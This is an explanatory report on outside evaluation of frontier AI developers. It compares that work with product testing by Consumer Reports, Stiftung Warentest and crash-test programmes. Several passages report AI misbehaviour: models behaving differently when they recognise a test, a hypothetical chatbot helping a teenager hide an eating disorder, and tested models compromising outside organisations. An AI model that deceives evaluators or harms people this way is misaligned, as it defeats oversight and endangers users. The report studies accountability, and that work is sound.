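# Can independent civil society evaluators hold frontier AI developers accountable?

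## What outside evaluators do and what accountability requires

Outside evaluators test artificial intelligence (AI) models and the companies that build them, but do not work for those companies. Most of their work concerns a handful of frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Such a model is the software behind a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude, and it can also write code, answer medical questions or operate a computer. The frontier moves as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best.

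An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The cheapest kind is a set of questions that software marks automatically. Other evaluations give the model a computer and a long task, such as breaking into a practice machine to find hidden text. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, uses all of these methods. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives a sense of how long the work takes: a few days for automated tests, one to two weeks when people probe the model by hand, and several weeks for a full evaluation.

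An audit is a broader kind of assessment, in which the auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard using non-public information, such as internal records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues judged at the end of 2025 that frontier AI did not yet have audits in this full sense, although the field of narrower assessments was growing.

The public learns about this work largely from the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Most frontier developers publish a system card or similar document, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). But the developer writes it and decides how much space outside testers get in it. Brundage and colleagues found cards that mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and many that didn't explain how the tests worked.

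Governments have begun to rely on outside checks. In December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

### Who the evaluators are

The term "external" covers evaluators that get their access and money in quite different ways. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies, asked OpenAI in a questionnaire who had tested its o3 model before release. OpenAI's answer, in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), named the British and American state institutes and, as "independent third party labs", METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

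State institutes are publicly funded. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release because developers have agreed to let it. It can also draw on government knowledge of security threats, which private testers lack.

Paid contractors have the developer as a client. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired the startup Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud.

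Invited nonprofits also depend on the developer for access, but they may refuse its money. Transluce, an American research nonprofit, began six weeks of work inside OpenAI in December 2026. Under the terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides the devices and desks, and approves each member of the team. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and the pilot falls short of that definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the actual arrangement as much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

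Uninvited testers open an account like any customer and test the public product without asking permission. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, have tested ChatGPT this way, posing as 13-year-olds.

Here, civil society evaluators are those that are neither state bodies nor commercial contractors. Transluce and the Center for Countering Digital Hate meet this definition, but the AI Security Institute and Irregular do not. An evaluator described as "embedded" may or may not meet it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting the inner workings of models. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, though he is otherwise complimentary about the choice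 of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

### From a finding to a consequence

Holding a developer accountable takes more than finding a fault. The evaluator must get access and publish its findings, the developer must respond, someone must verify the response, and a consequence must follow if the response is missing or lacks substance. This accountability chain can fail at any of the five steps.

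In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit suspects that a popular chatbot gives unsafe advice to children in long conversations. When a 14-year-old asks how to hide an eating disorder from her parents, the chatbot refuses in the first few minutes but helps her after an hour of conversation.

The nonprofit needs hundreds of hour-long conversations to show that this is a pattern, and it needs the developer's logs and a version of the model without the usual filters to show why it happens. The developer can refuse to provide these or suspend the test accounts, leaving the nonprofit with only anecdotal evidence for its suspicion. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) observes that whoever controls access has a de facto veto over the whole evaluation. Transluce's terms give OpenAI a mild version of that veto, since Transluce's staff can ask for more access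 as they work but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will at least publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

Suppose instead that the developer invites the nonprofit to test an unreleased model, and the fault turns up in six conversations out of ten. What the nonprofit can publish then depends on its contract. The sample clauses in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to submit publications for written approval. They also treat the outputs of unreleased models, and anything testers discover by using them, as confidential. Under those terms, the finding may never be published. The 2026 pilots are less restrictive. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI has a redaction right, meaning it can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and results on models used only inside the company stay unpublished.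 Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Delay is a lesser obstacle. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That wait makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify to parents whose child is using the chatbot in the meantime.

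After the nonprofit publishes a finding, the developer may acknowledge it but change nothing. Or it may block only the exact phrases the nonprofit printed, so that the same request in other words still works. Developers sometimes respond properly. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American state institutes found before release and that developers then addressed. When outside reviewers criticised OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest, so outsiders can challenge its reasoning. Fixing a problem quietly before launch may protect users just as well, but it gives outsiders no way to judge the company.

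In the invented case, the developer now announces that a new safeguard has cut the failures by 90%. The nonprofit's contract has run out, so it won't be checking this claim. This is typical, since most outside assessments are done only once, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders the access to assess them again. The uninvited tester, however, can repeat its conversations on the public product whenever it likes, but if the failures no longer appear, that might be only because the developer trained the model on the published conversations.

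If the retest shows that the fault remains, someone must be able to impose consequences on the developer. That could be a regulator that can fine it, a court, an insurer, a large customer about to sign a contract, or enough parents to reduce its subscriptions noticeably. The nonprofit has none of these powers and can only supply evidence to those who do. If none of them acts, the finding has no consequences for the developer. The Transluce pilot instead gives the unredacted findings to an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints. The committee's members have authority over the company, but they are still inside the organisation under review.

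### How a model differs from a kettle

Very little about testing consumer products applies to AI. A consumer magazine that tests kettles buys them in a shop, times how long they take to boil and checks whether the handle gets hot. Anyone can repeat the test, and the kettle on sale next month will be the same.

The riskiest model may not be publicly available. Developers use new models for their own research and programming before releasing them, and may never release some. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers such models at four developers, which gave the nonprofit access to their most capable ones. Outside testers cannot see these models unless a developer invites them, and those who are invited may, like Transluce, have to keep quiet about them.

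The product also changes after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The AI Security Institute lists changes that should trigger a new test: a significant update, a new tool such as web search, the capacity to handle more text, or extra training for a particular field. Some triggers are outside the developer's control. If a third party writes better software for running models as agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), a model that appeared harmless in last year's tests may be able to do more today.

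Evaluators also have to decide what to measure, and "safe for a teenager" has no unit the way boiling time does. In its early account of the work, the AI Security Institute thought the science too young for evaluations to certify any system as safe. One difficulty is that a model may score poorly either because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to bring it out, when better instructions, added tools or a little further training might have done so. Tests can therefore give much stronger evidence that a dangerous ability is present than that it is absent. Testers also cannot directly try the worst cases, such as making a weapon, so they have to use substitute tasks and then show that performance on these reflects performance on the real ones.

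Buyers cannot make up the gap. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, compare AI to what economists call a credence good, whose customers cannot judge its quality directly and so rely on published scores.

Testing can also do damage. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with the testing firm Irregular. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular had in effect left the connection open, and in one scenario an invented target had the same name as a real website. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

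Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions limits only while a regulator was testing them. Volkswagen's engineers had to program the deception, whereas a model may learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

### Five questions for any evaluator

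For all these differences, the same five questions apply to a magazine with a kettle and to a nonprofit with a chatbot.

An evaluator's independence depends on more than who owns it. Anderljung and colleagues look at who selects and pays the evaluator, who sets the scope and methods, who grants access and who controls what happens to the results. A developer can control all four without owning any share of the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, stay free of developer ownership and have no other significant business with developers.

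OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, says that no payment depends on the result, and notes that some decline the money. These terms address the incentive to give a favourable result in exchange for payment, but they do less about an evaluator's wish to be hired again. That is a persistent weakness of issuer-pays arrangements, in which the firm being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. Free use of a model is also a form of compensation.

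Evaluators face legal risk whether or not the developer invited them. Invited testers sign a confidentiality agreement, which they could breach. Uninvited testers may breach the product's terms of use, and so risk losing their accounts or being sued. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects testers from such penalties if they act in good faith.

A firm may be able to game a test by raising its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. How easily it can do so depends in large part on how much it knows about the test in advance and how closely the test resembles ordinary use.

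A redesigned product, a withdrawn claim or a new rule is better evidence that an evaluation changed something than press coverage, which is easy to count but proves little. There must also be some reason to think that the firm or the government would not have made the change anyway.

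## Product tests by Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest

Consumer Reports is an American nonprofit that has tested consumer goods since 1936. Germany's federal parliament set up its counterpart, the foundation Stiftung Warentest, in 1964. Neither can fine a company or order a product off the shelves, so their influence depends on their readers. *Stiftung Warentest*, a profile by the European consumer federation BEUC, puts public awareness of the German foundation above 90%. According to *Industrievertretung in der Stiftung Warentest*, a guide for companies from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), three in four Germans regularly consult the foundation, the consumer advice centres or similar bodies before buying something.

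### How a product gets its grade

Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest both buy products anonymously in shops, because a maker that knew its product would be tested could pick out its best sample or build a special one. Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing* describes "secret shoppers" who pay the full retail price, and the organisation accepts no free samples for testing. It buys some goods, such as paint and food, in several parts of the country because they vary by region. When Stiftung Warentest assesses a service, its testers pose as ordinary customers.

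The next step is a test protocol, which turns a vague quality into something an engineer can measure. For its 2023 test of gas barbecues, Stiftung Warentest used an infrared camera to measure how much the temperature varied across each grate, since an evenly heated grate browns all the sausages alike. Consumer Reports bases its protocols partly on government and industry standards and partly on its own standards, which aim to reproduce ordinary use. It does much of the testing itself, in 63 laboratories and at a 327-acre car-testing centre. Stiftung Warentest sends the products it buys to independent laboratories, which test them to its specifications.

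The German foundation gives industry a formal say at this stage through an advisory board, the *Fachbeirat*, which discusses the draft protocol and includes members from manufacturers. The Federation of German Industries publishes a handbook for these members, and the ninth edition appeared in 2009 (BDI, 2009). In a dispute over a rear-mounted bicycle carrier, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 19.01.2023* (2023) records that makers of the selected carriers attended the board's meeting and then received a modified protocol dated 26 June 2020. After the laboratory had finished, the tester sent the carrier's manufacturer a spreadsheet. Despite this consultation, the manufacturer got the lowest grade and went to court.

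Consulting manufacturers about a test can catch mistakes before the results are published, but it also tells them what the test will measure. This does little harm when the product is a bicycle carrier, because the tester buys from stock already in shops and the manufacturer needs months to redesign the product. An AI developer that learned the questions in advance could train its model on them much faster.

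Consumer Reports thinks some firms design for its tests. It says that companies sometimes adopt its standards in their own quality departments to gain an edge over competitors, and that some of its methods have become industry standards. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how well the test reproduces ordinary use. A dishwasher built to pass a realistic test will also clean dishes better at home.

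The testers then combine their measurements into one overall rating. Stiftung Warentest gives each group of measurements a percentage weight and publishes the weights with the results. It can also mark a product down for a serious fault, so that a barbecue that cooks well but burns the user's hand does not average out as good. There are five grades, from "very good" to *mangelhaft*, which English texts translate as "poor" or "unsatisfactory". According to Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2023*, the foundation gives no overall quality grade when it has tested only some aspects of a product.

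Each year Consumer Reports invites roughly 3 million members to report on products they own, which gives it evidence that no laboratory could produce in a few weeks. It uses the answers to predict how often each brand's products will break down and how satisfied their owners will be, and combines these predictions with the laboratory results in the overall score. No measurement can settle how much weight reliability should get relative to performance, and a reader with different priorities might reasonably rank the same products differently.

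### Firms that advertise with a good grade

A good rating is worth money to the company that receives it. For decades Consumer Reports refused to let companies quote its ratings in advertisements, because readers might mistake a quotation for an endorsement. But in 1983 a federal appeals court lifted an injunction against television commercials that quoted the magazine's favourable review of a Regina vacuum cleaner, because the quotation was probably fair use.

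Stiftung Warentest permits such advertising for a fee. A manufacturer that wants to print the foundation's logo on its packaging can buy a licence through RAL, a separate nonprofit company. The licence gives the foundation a needed way to control how firms use the grade. Stiftung Warentest's *Werbung mit Tests* (2026) notes that manufacturers like to advertise with the logo and make mistakes when they do.

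The foundation also goes to court against companies that profit from its results without paying. The technology site chip.de published articles listing the foundation's test winners, including washing machines, next to links to online shops, and earned a commission when readers bought something through the links. *Stiftung Warentest gewinnt gegen chip.de* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a judgment in which the Frankfurt regional court prohibited this practice. The site had more than 20 million users a month in 2024, and over a quarter of its advertising revenue came from transactions such as these commissions. Stiftung Warentest charges €4.90 for a single test, and few people will pay that if they can find the winner elsewhere for free.

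### What each source of money could distort

Consumer Reports expects to spend more than $30 million in its coming financial year on testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services, or about $3,000 each. It relies mostly on millions of members and hundreds of thousands of donors. It carries no advertising, so a manufacturer cannot punish a bad review by cancelling its advertisements.

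A magazine that depends on subscribers has a reason to be entertaining. When the loudspeaker maker Bose sued over a Consumer Reports review, the trial judge noted a suggestion in the testimony that the magazine had used sarcasm to raise its circulation, though he did not treat this as proof of anything. A magazine funded by subscribers also has a reason to favour tests of things they are thinking of buying. Grants and large donations can pay for work that subscribers would not, but they let donors influence which subjects get attention.

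Consumer Reports also earns some commercial income by selling subscriptions to its data and research to manufacturers, regulators and researchers, and by taking commissions from retailer links on its website. Neither arrangement lets a manufacturer choose its tester or buy a better score. However, some of the firms whose products it grades are also its data customers. It also earns a commission only if the reader buys something, so a verdict that none of the products is worth having would earn it nothing.

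Stiftung Warentest earns most of its income by selling magazines, books and access to its website. The state has also given it grants and an endowment, partly to replace the income it loses because it may not carry advertising. A government that funds a tester might want lenient treatment for companies in which it has a stake, and the German state owns the national railway and part of Deutsche Telekom. It might also put pressure on a tester whose results embarrassed a ministry. An endowment reduces that risk because its returns don't depend on test results, although they do depend on financial markets. Logo licences create a different incentive, to give good grades, because firms don't pay to advertise bad ones.

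None of these funding sources is free of influence, but neither tester depends on the firm it is judging. AI evaluators would find this hard to copy. Someone who pays €4.90 for a test of washing machines gets help with a purchase, but a finding that a model could help someone build a weapon mostly protects people who aren't customers of the developer and have no particular reason to subscribe. That work needs funding from a government, a donor or a levy on the industry, such as a pooled fund.

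### American law and the state of the tester's mind

In May 1970 Consumer Reports reviewed the Bose 901, an unconventional loudspeaker, and wrote that the sound of individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Bose asked for a retraction, did not get one, and sued Consumers Union, as the magazine's publisher was then called, for disparaging its product. The trial on liability took 19 days, and Arnold Seligson, the engineer who had supervised the listening test, testified for almost six of them.

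Under cross-examination, Seligson drew a sketch that showed the sound he had heard moving back and forth along the wall between the two speakers. The judge concluded that "about the room" was false and that Seligson, as an intelligent man with a good command of English, must have known it. At a separate trial on damages, another judge found that Bose had lost 824 sales because of the sentence, at a profit of $129 each. The court awarded Bose $106,296 for those sales, plus $9,000 that it had spent trying to limit the harm.

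The appeals court overturned the judgment. The trial judge had classed Bose as a public figure, and under American law a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases. The appeals court found no such proof, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its decision by six votes to three in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). Seligson had described the sound badly and later tried to defend his wording, but that did not show that he knew of the error when he wrote the review.

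The ruling also requires appeal judges to examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves rather than simply defer to the trial judge, so a tester that loses in front of an unsympathetic judge gets a real second hearing. The protection has two limits. First, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Bose was a public figure, because nobody had contested the point on appeal. Bose had sought reviews of an unusual product, and a manufacturer that had kept quiet might argue that it should face a lighter burden of proof. Second, the case took fourteen years from the article to the final ruling.

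The trial judge also rejected Bose's complaint that its speaker deserved a higher rating for sound quality, because sound quality is a matter of opinion and nobody can prove an opinion true or false. The legal risk to the testers came from one descriptive sentence elsewhere in the review.

In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "not acceptable" because it tipped up in a sharp avoidance manoeuvre. Suzuki sued in 1996 over how the magazine had conducted the test, after an anniversary issue mentioned it again. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2000, but the federal appeals court for the western states revived it in 2002. The Samurai had not tipped on the magazine's usual course. Staff then laid out a course with a tighter turn and kept driving until the vehicle tipped, and there was evidence that an editor had offered to roll it himself if nobody else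 could.

Consumers Union explained that the Samurai had nearly tipped over while a staff member was driving it at the track, which suggested that the usual course was missing a real danger. Without deciding which account was right, the appeals court held that a jury could find that the staff had set out to produce a particular result, and that this could amount to actual malice.

The Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2003, and the parties settled in July 2004. Consumers Union paid no money and made no retraction, but it clarified that when it said the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns," it was referring to the severe turns in its test and never meant to imply that this happened in routine driving.

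Expert red-teamers change their requests to a chatbot until a safeguard fails, which is roughly how the magazine's drivers tested the Samurai. This is a legitimate way to find a fault, but the report is misleading if it omits how many attempts the testers made or how far they had moved from ordinary use. Judging by the Suzuki litigation, a developer's lawyers would probably ask for internal messages about what the testers had hoped to find.

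The outcomes of such lawsuits vary. Isuzu also sued over a similar rating for its Trooper, and in 2000 a jury decided that several of the magazine's statements were false but awarded no damages. The retailer Sharper Image sued over poor reviews of its air purifier, but a federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2004 under a state law against suits that punish people for speaking on public issues. Sharper Image agreed to pay $525,000 towards Consumers Union's legal costs. Such laws can spare testers years of litigation, but not every American state has a strong one.

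### German law and the quality of the test

German courts look mainly at how the tester conducted the test. The leading case is a dispute over ski bindings, which the Federal Court of Justice decided in Stiftung Warentest's favour in December 1975. The court held that a product test is protected if the tester is neutral, has the necessary expertise and makes a genuine effort to be objective. Such a tester has wide discretion in choosing products, examining them and presenting the results. Its methods and conclusions must be defensible, but they need not be correct in every respect.

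This leaves a dissatisfied manufacturer with limited options, which the Federation of German Industries (BDI) covers in a guide, *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*. A manufacturer is unlikely to win by arguing that taste should have counted for more than price, but has a better chance if it can point to a false statement of fact.

The chocolate maker Ritter Sport took Stiftung Warentest to court over a product test. In late 2013 the foundation had given the company's whole-hazelnut chocolate the lowest grade because of its label. The ingredients list named a natural flavouring, but the foundation wrote that the chocolate contained chemically produced piperonal, a vanilla-like substance. Its laboratory had detected piperonal, but the foundation had only inferred how the supplier made it, because it had concluded that nobody could extract enough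 from plants at a commercial scale. The supplier insisted that its product was natural. A Munich court barred the foundation from repeating the claim, and in September 2014 the city's higher regional court upheld the injunction because readers would think the foundation had proved something it had only deduced.

The same higher court ruled against the foundation again that December, this time over a list of dubious investments. The list wrongly stated that prosecutors were investigating the people behind one company. LHR, the company's law firm, reports that breaking the temporary injunction carried a penalty of up to €250,000, or six months' imprisonment. In both disputes the foundation had to stop making a statement, though the court did not need to find that anyone had lied.

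In a 2020 test, Stiftung Warentest rated a smoke alarm made by Pyrexx "poor". The foundation withdrew the grade years later, after it emerged that unsuitable test conditions had put the product at a disadvantage. Pyrexx sued for the business it had lost in the meantime, and the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt ruled that the foundation is liable in principle. That ruling does not settle the amount of damages. Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026), a commentary in a trade publication, calls the ruling a turning point for product testing in Germany.

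How far the ruling departs from the 1975 standard is less certain. A cautious reading is that the discretion allowed under that standard does not cover a tester that failed to check whether its test conditions suited the product. MTR Legal's *Frankfurt Higher Regional Court*, a law firm's summary, describes a stricter rule, under which a tester's verdict is permissible only if the test procedure was comprehensible, appropriate and free of errors. Taken literally, that rule would be far stricter than a duty to make a genuine effort, and hardly any tester could meet it. The cautious reading fits better with German law, which normally awards damages only for conduct that was at least negligent, and with the summary's statement that much depends on how carefully the tester conducted and documented its work.

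Even on that reading, German law differs greatly from American law. Under the standard that the courts applied to Bose, Pyrexx would have had to show that the foundation knew its result was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In Frankfurt, a flawed test was enough to make the foundation liable. An AI evaluator working in Germany would benefit from keeping records of why it chose each test condition. A small nonprofit could not pay damages as easily as a foundation with an endowment.

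### The car-seat test that Consumer Reports withdrew

The most serious known error by either body concerned infant car seats. On 4 January 2007 Consumer Reports published crash tests of 12 models and said only two had performed well. Some of the others had come off their bases or twisted violently. The magazine said its side-impact test simulated a crash at 38 miles per hour (61 km/h), in line with the government's side-impact tests of cars.

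The federal road safety agency examined the data and repeated the test at the stated speed, and the seats stayed on their bases. An outside laboratory had run the original tests for the magazine, with forces equivalent to a car being struck at more than 70 miles per hour. Consumer Reports withdrew the article on 18 January, two weeks after publication, then asked outside experts to investigate and published an account of what had gone wrong.

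For those two weeks, parents had reason to distrust seats that worked. Some may have stopped using them, which would have been far more dangerous than any fault in the test. The error was corrected quickly because the magazine had stated the speed it believed it had used, and a public agency had the equipment to repeat the crash. Pyrexx, by contrast, had to wait years. If an AI evaluator published an alarming score without its test conditions, an error of this kind would be very hard to find.

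### The Tesla Model 3 and its brakes

The best-documented success took nine days and concerned the Tesla Model 3. Consumer Reports needed nobody's permission to test the car because it buys its cars like any other customer. In emergency braking from 60 miles per hour (97 km/h), the Model 3 took 152 feet (46 metres) to stop, 7 feet longer than a Ford F-150, a full-sized pickup truck, and 25 feet longer than Tesla's Model X. On 21 May 2018 the magazine published its review and declined to recommend the car, a decision that Fortune (2018) attributed to the brakes. The magazine had also criticised the controls, most of which the driver had to work through a touchscreen.

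Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, first questioned the result. In a post on 22 May, which Fortune (2018) reproduced, he called it "very strange" and said that other reviewers had confirmed the car's good stopping distance, but acknowledged that individual cars might vary or that the software might need adjusting. By 27 May, according to Fortune (2018), he was announcing that customers had begun to receive an update that would shorten the stopping distance by about 20 feet when the driver braked hard several times in a row, and he thanked Consumer Reports for "excellent critical feedback".

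The update changed the antilock braking software, and Tesla sent it to the cars wirelessly. Consumer Reports downloaded it and repeated the test. The car now stopped in 133 feet (41 metres), 19 feet shorter than before. That distance was typical for a compact luxury car and matched the figure Tesla gave for its own tests on the same tyres. On 30 May the magazine recommended the Model 3. Green Car Reports reported that the overall score had risen from 72 to 77 out of 100, level with the BMW 3 Series.

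This case shows every step of the accountability chain. Consumer Reports had access because the car was on sale, it published the stopping distance it measured, and Tesla responded with a specific change. Consumer Reports could then check that change by repeating the test. Tesla had a reason to respond even though no regulator had threatened it, because the car was missing a recommendation from a magazine that car buyers trust. The original Model 3 easily met the federal brake standard, which allows a car about 230 feet to stop from a slightly higher speed.

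Tesla might eventually have found the problem on its own, but the review probably led it to fix the problem sooner. Musk at first doubted the result, the fix followed within a week, and he credited the magazine by name.

The case was also unusually easy because stopping distance is a single number that both sides accepted as meaningful, and Tesla could fix the problem with software. Jake Fisher, the magazine's director of auto testing, had tested more than 1,000 cars in 19 years and had never before seen a wireless update improve a car's performance on the track. The other complaints took longer to settle. Musk said that Tesla had already changed its production line to reduce wind noise, soften the ride and improve the rear seat. To check this, the magazine had to rent a newer car from Tesla, and it does not use rented cars for its formal scores.

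Like a test result for an AI model, the new result held only until the next update, which could have lengthened the stopping distance again. Consumer Reports said it would keep evaluating Tesla's updates and change its scores when necessary. It also noted that Musk had promised the best brakes in the car's class, and that the Model 3 still did not have them.

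## Crash-test ratings by US insurers and Euro NCAP

Since the 1990s, two organisations have pushed manufacturers to build stronger cars by crashing new models and publishing how well each one protected the people inside. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates cars sold in the United States, and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates cars sold in Europe. Neither can keep an unsafe car off the market. Strengthening a car's body also takes longer and costs more than updating its software, which is how Tesla fixed the Model 3's brakes.

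### Who pays, and who supplies the cars

Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959 to support other organisations' work on road safety, and about a decade later it became a research body in its own right, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Insurers and their associations still provide all its funding. It has more than 100 member companies, which collect 94% of private car liability premiums in the US, according to IIHS-HLDI's *Membership*. These companies pay out after crashes, so they benefit from safer cars whichever manufacturer builds them.

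Insurers' interests seem to affect what IIHS tests. IIHS (2025) says it began rating head restraints because neck sprains are the injury Americans report most often in car insurance claims. It also rates systems that stop a car from reversing into things, because those crashes lead to many claims even though they seldom hurt anyone badly.

IIHS buys its test cars from dealers. A manufacturer that wants a car tested outside the normal schedule reimburses IIHS for the price, as IIHS-HLDI's *About our tests* explains. Manufacturers also run some of the tests themselves. Insurance Journal's *Institute's Revamp of Crash Tests Puts Manufacturers in Driver's Seat* (2006) reports that IIHS began by accepting manufacturers' own results for redesigned cars whose predecessors had earned the top rating, and ran audit tests to check them. The current rules, in IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024),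 require the manufacturer to submit video, measurements and the dummy's sensor readings. A manufacturer with no record at IIHS can submit very few results of its own. IIHS destroys the detailed data once it has settled the rating, so outsiders cannot recheck its judgment.

Euro NCAP's members are governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies. Each member sponsors at least one model a year, and manufacturers often sponsor their own cars so that the result appears when the car goes on sale. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle specification sponsorship testing and retesting protocol*, whoever nominates a model pays for its tests and for publishing the result.

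This is partly an issuer-pays arrangement, but the manufacturer can't choose a more lenient evaluator. Euro NCAP writes the rules and selects the cars, and independent laboratories test them. *The Car Selection Explained* says that Euro NCAP generally buys cars anonymously from dealers, up to four per assessment, and informs the manufacturer once they reach the laboratory. Anonymous buying is possible only when the model is already on sale.

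### How a crash becomes a rating

In the IIHS small overlap test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour (64 km/h) with only the outer quarter of its front. This imitates a collision with a tree, a pole or the corner of another vehicle. Sensors in a dummy the size of an average man record the forces on its body. Engineers measure how far the wreckage pushed into the space around the dummy and judge how well the belt and airbags controlled its movement. IIHS uses these results to rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

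The dummy represents one body in one position, and a taller driver or one sitting closer to the wheel might fare worse. Measuring damage to the compartment as well helps account for those drivers.

Euro NCAP originally awarded up to four stars for protecting adults in the car, and now awards up to five overall. Since January 2026 it has scored each car out of 100 in four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and help after a crash. Each area has minimum thresholds, so excellent warning systems cannot make up for a weak body.

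### The first European results

Until 1997, a European manufacturer had to pass only basic legal crash tests, and nobody published the results. On 4 February that year, Euro NCAP released ratings for seven small cars, with a maximum of four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars, the popular Rover 100 got one, and the other four cars got two.

Manufacturers attacked the tests. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) records their claim that four stars were impossible. The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP*, by one of the programme's founding members, reports the complaint that cars would have to be built like battering rams. Five months after these complaints, the Volvo S40 became the only one of 13 family cars to get four stars.

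The S40 proved the manufacturers wrong about what was possible, but five months is too short a time to design a car, so it is not evidence that the ratings had already improved anything. The Rover 100 is better evidence that the ratings created commercial pressure. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that the car went off sale soon after its result because the result put off so many buyers, though the design dated from 1980 and might not have lasted much longer anyway.

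By 2017, nine in ten cars sold in Europe had a Euro NCAP rating. The programme had published more than 630 ratings and spent over €160 million on testing, or roughly €250,000 per rating, excluding the cost of the cars.

### The small overlap test and the untested side

By 2012 almost every new car in America earned a good rating in the older IIHS frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. But drivers of good-rated cars were still being killed or seriously injured in frontal crashes, and in about a quarter of those crashes the impact involved a smaller share of the car's width. Such an impact often misses the main beams at the front of the car.

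IIHS introduced the small overlap test in August 2012 with 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. According to Insurance Journal (2012), only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good, and the Infiniti G was rated acceptable. Four cars were rated marginal and four poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4. The next year, 11 of 13 small sport utility vehicles (SUVs) were rated marginal or poor. *2013 Toyota RAV4 Poor in Small Overlap Test* reports that the RAV4 was rated poor and that Toyota said it was working on its score.

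Manufacturers responded quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. Of all the cars IIHS tested, about 10% were rated good and 40% poor when the programme began. By 2023 virtually all were rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

However, IIHS had been testing only the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. In 2016 its engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three SUVs would have been rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The wreckage came up to 13 inches (33 cm) further into the RAV4's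 compartment than on the driver's side, and the door opened, which could have let a passenger fall out.

Three of the seven did not have a one-sided design. The Tucson's and Honda CR-V's results differed between sides no more than two tests of the same car might, and the Buick Encore lost marks because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The other four had clearly weaker passenger sides. Engineers could see the difference on the RAV4 and the Rogue once they removed the bumper covers. Inspection alone would have missed it on the Forester and the Mazda CX-5, which looked the same on both sides. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on one side.

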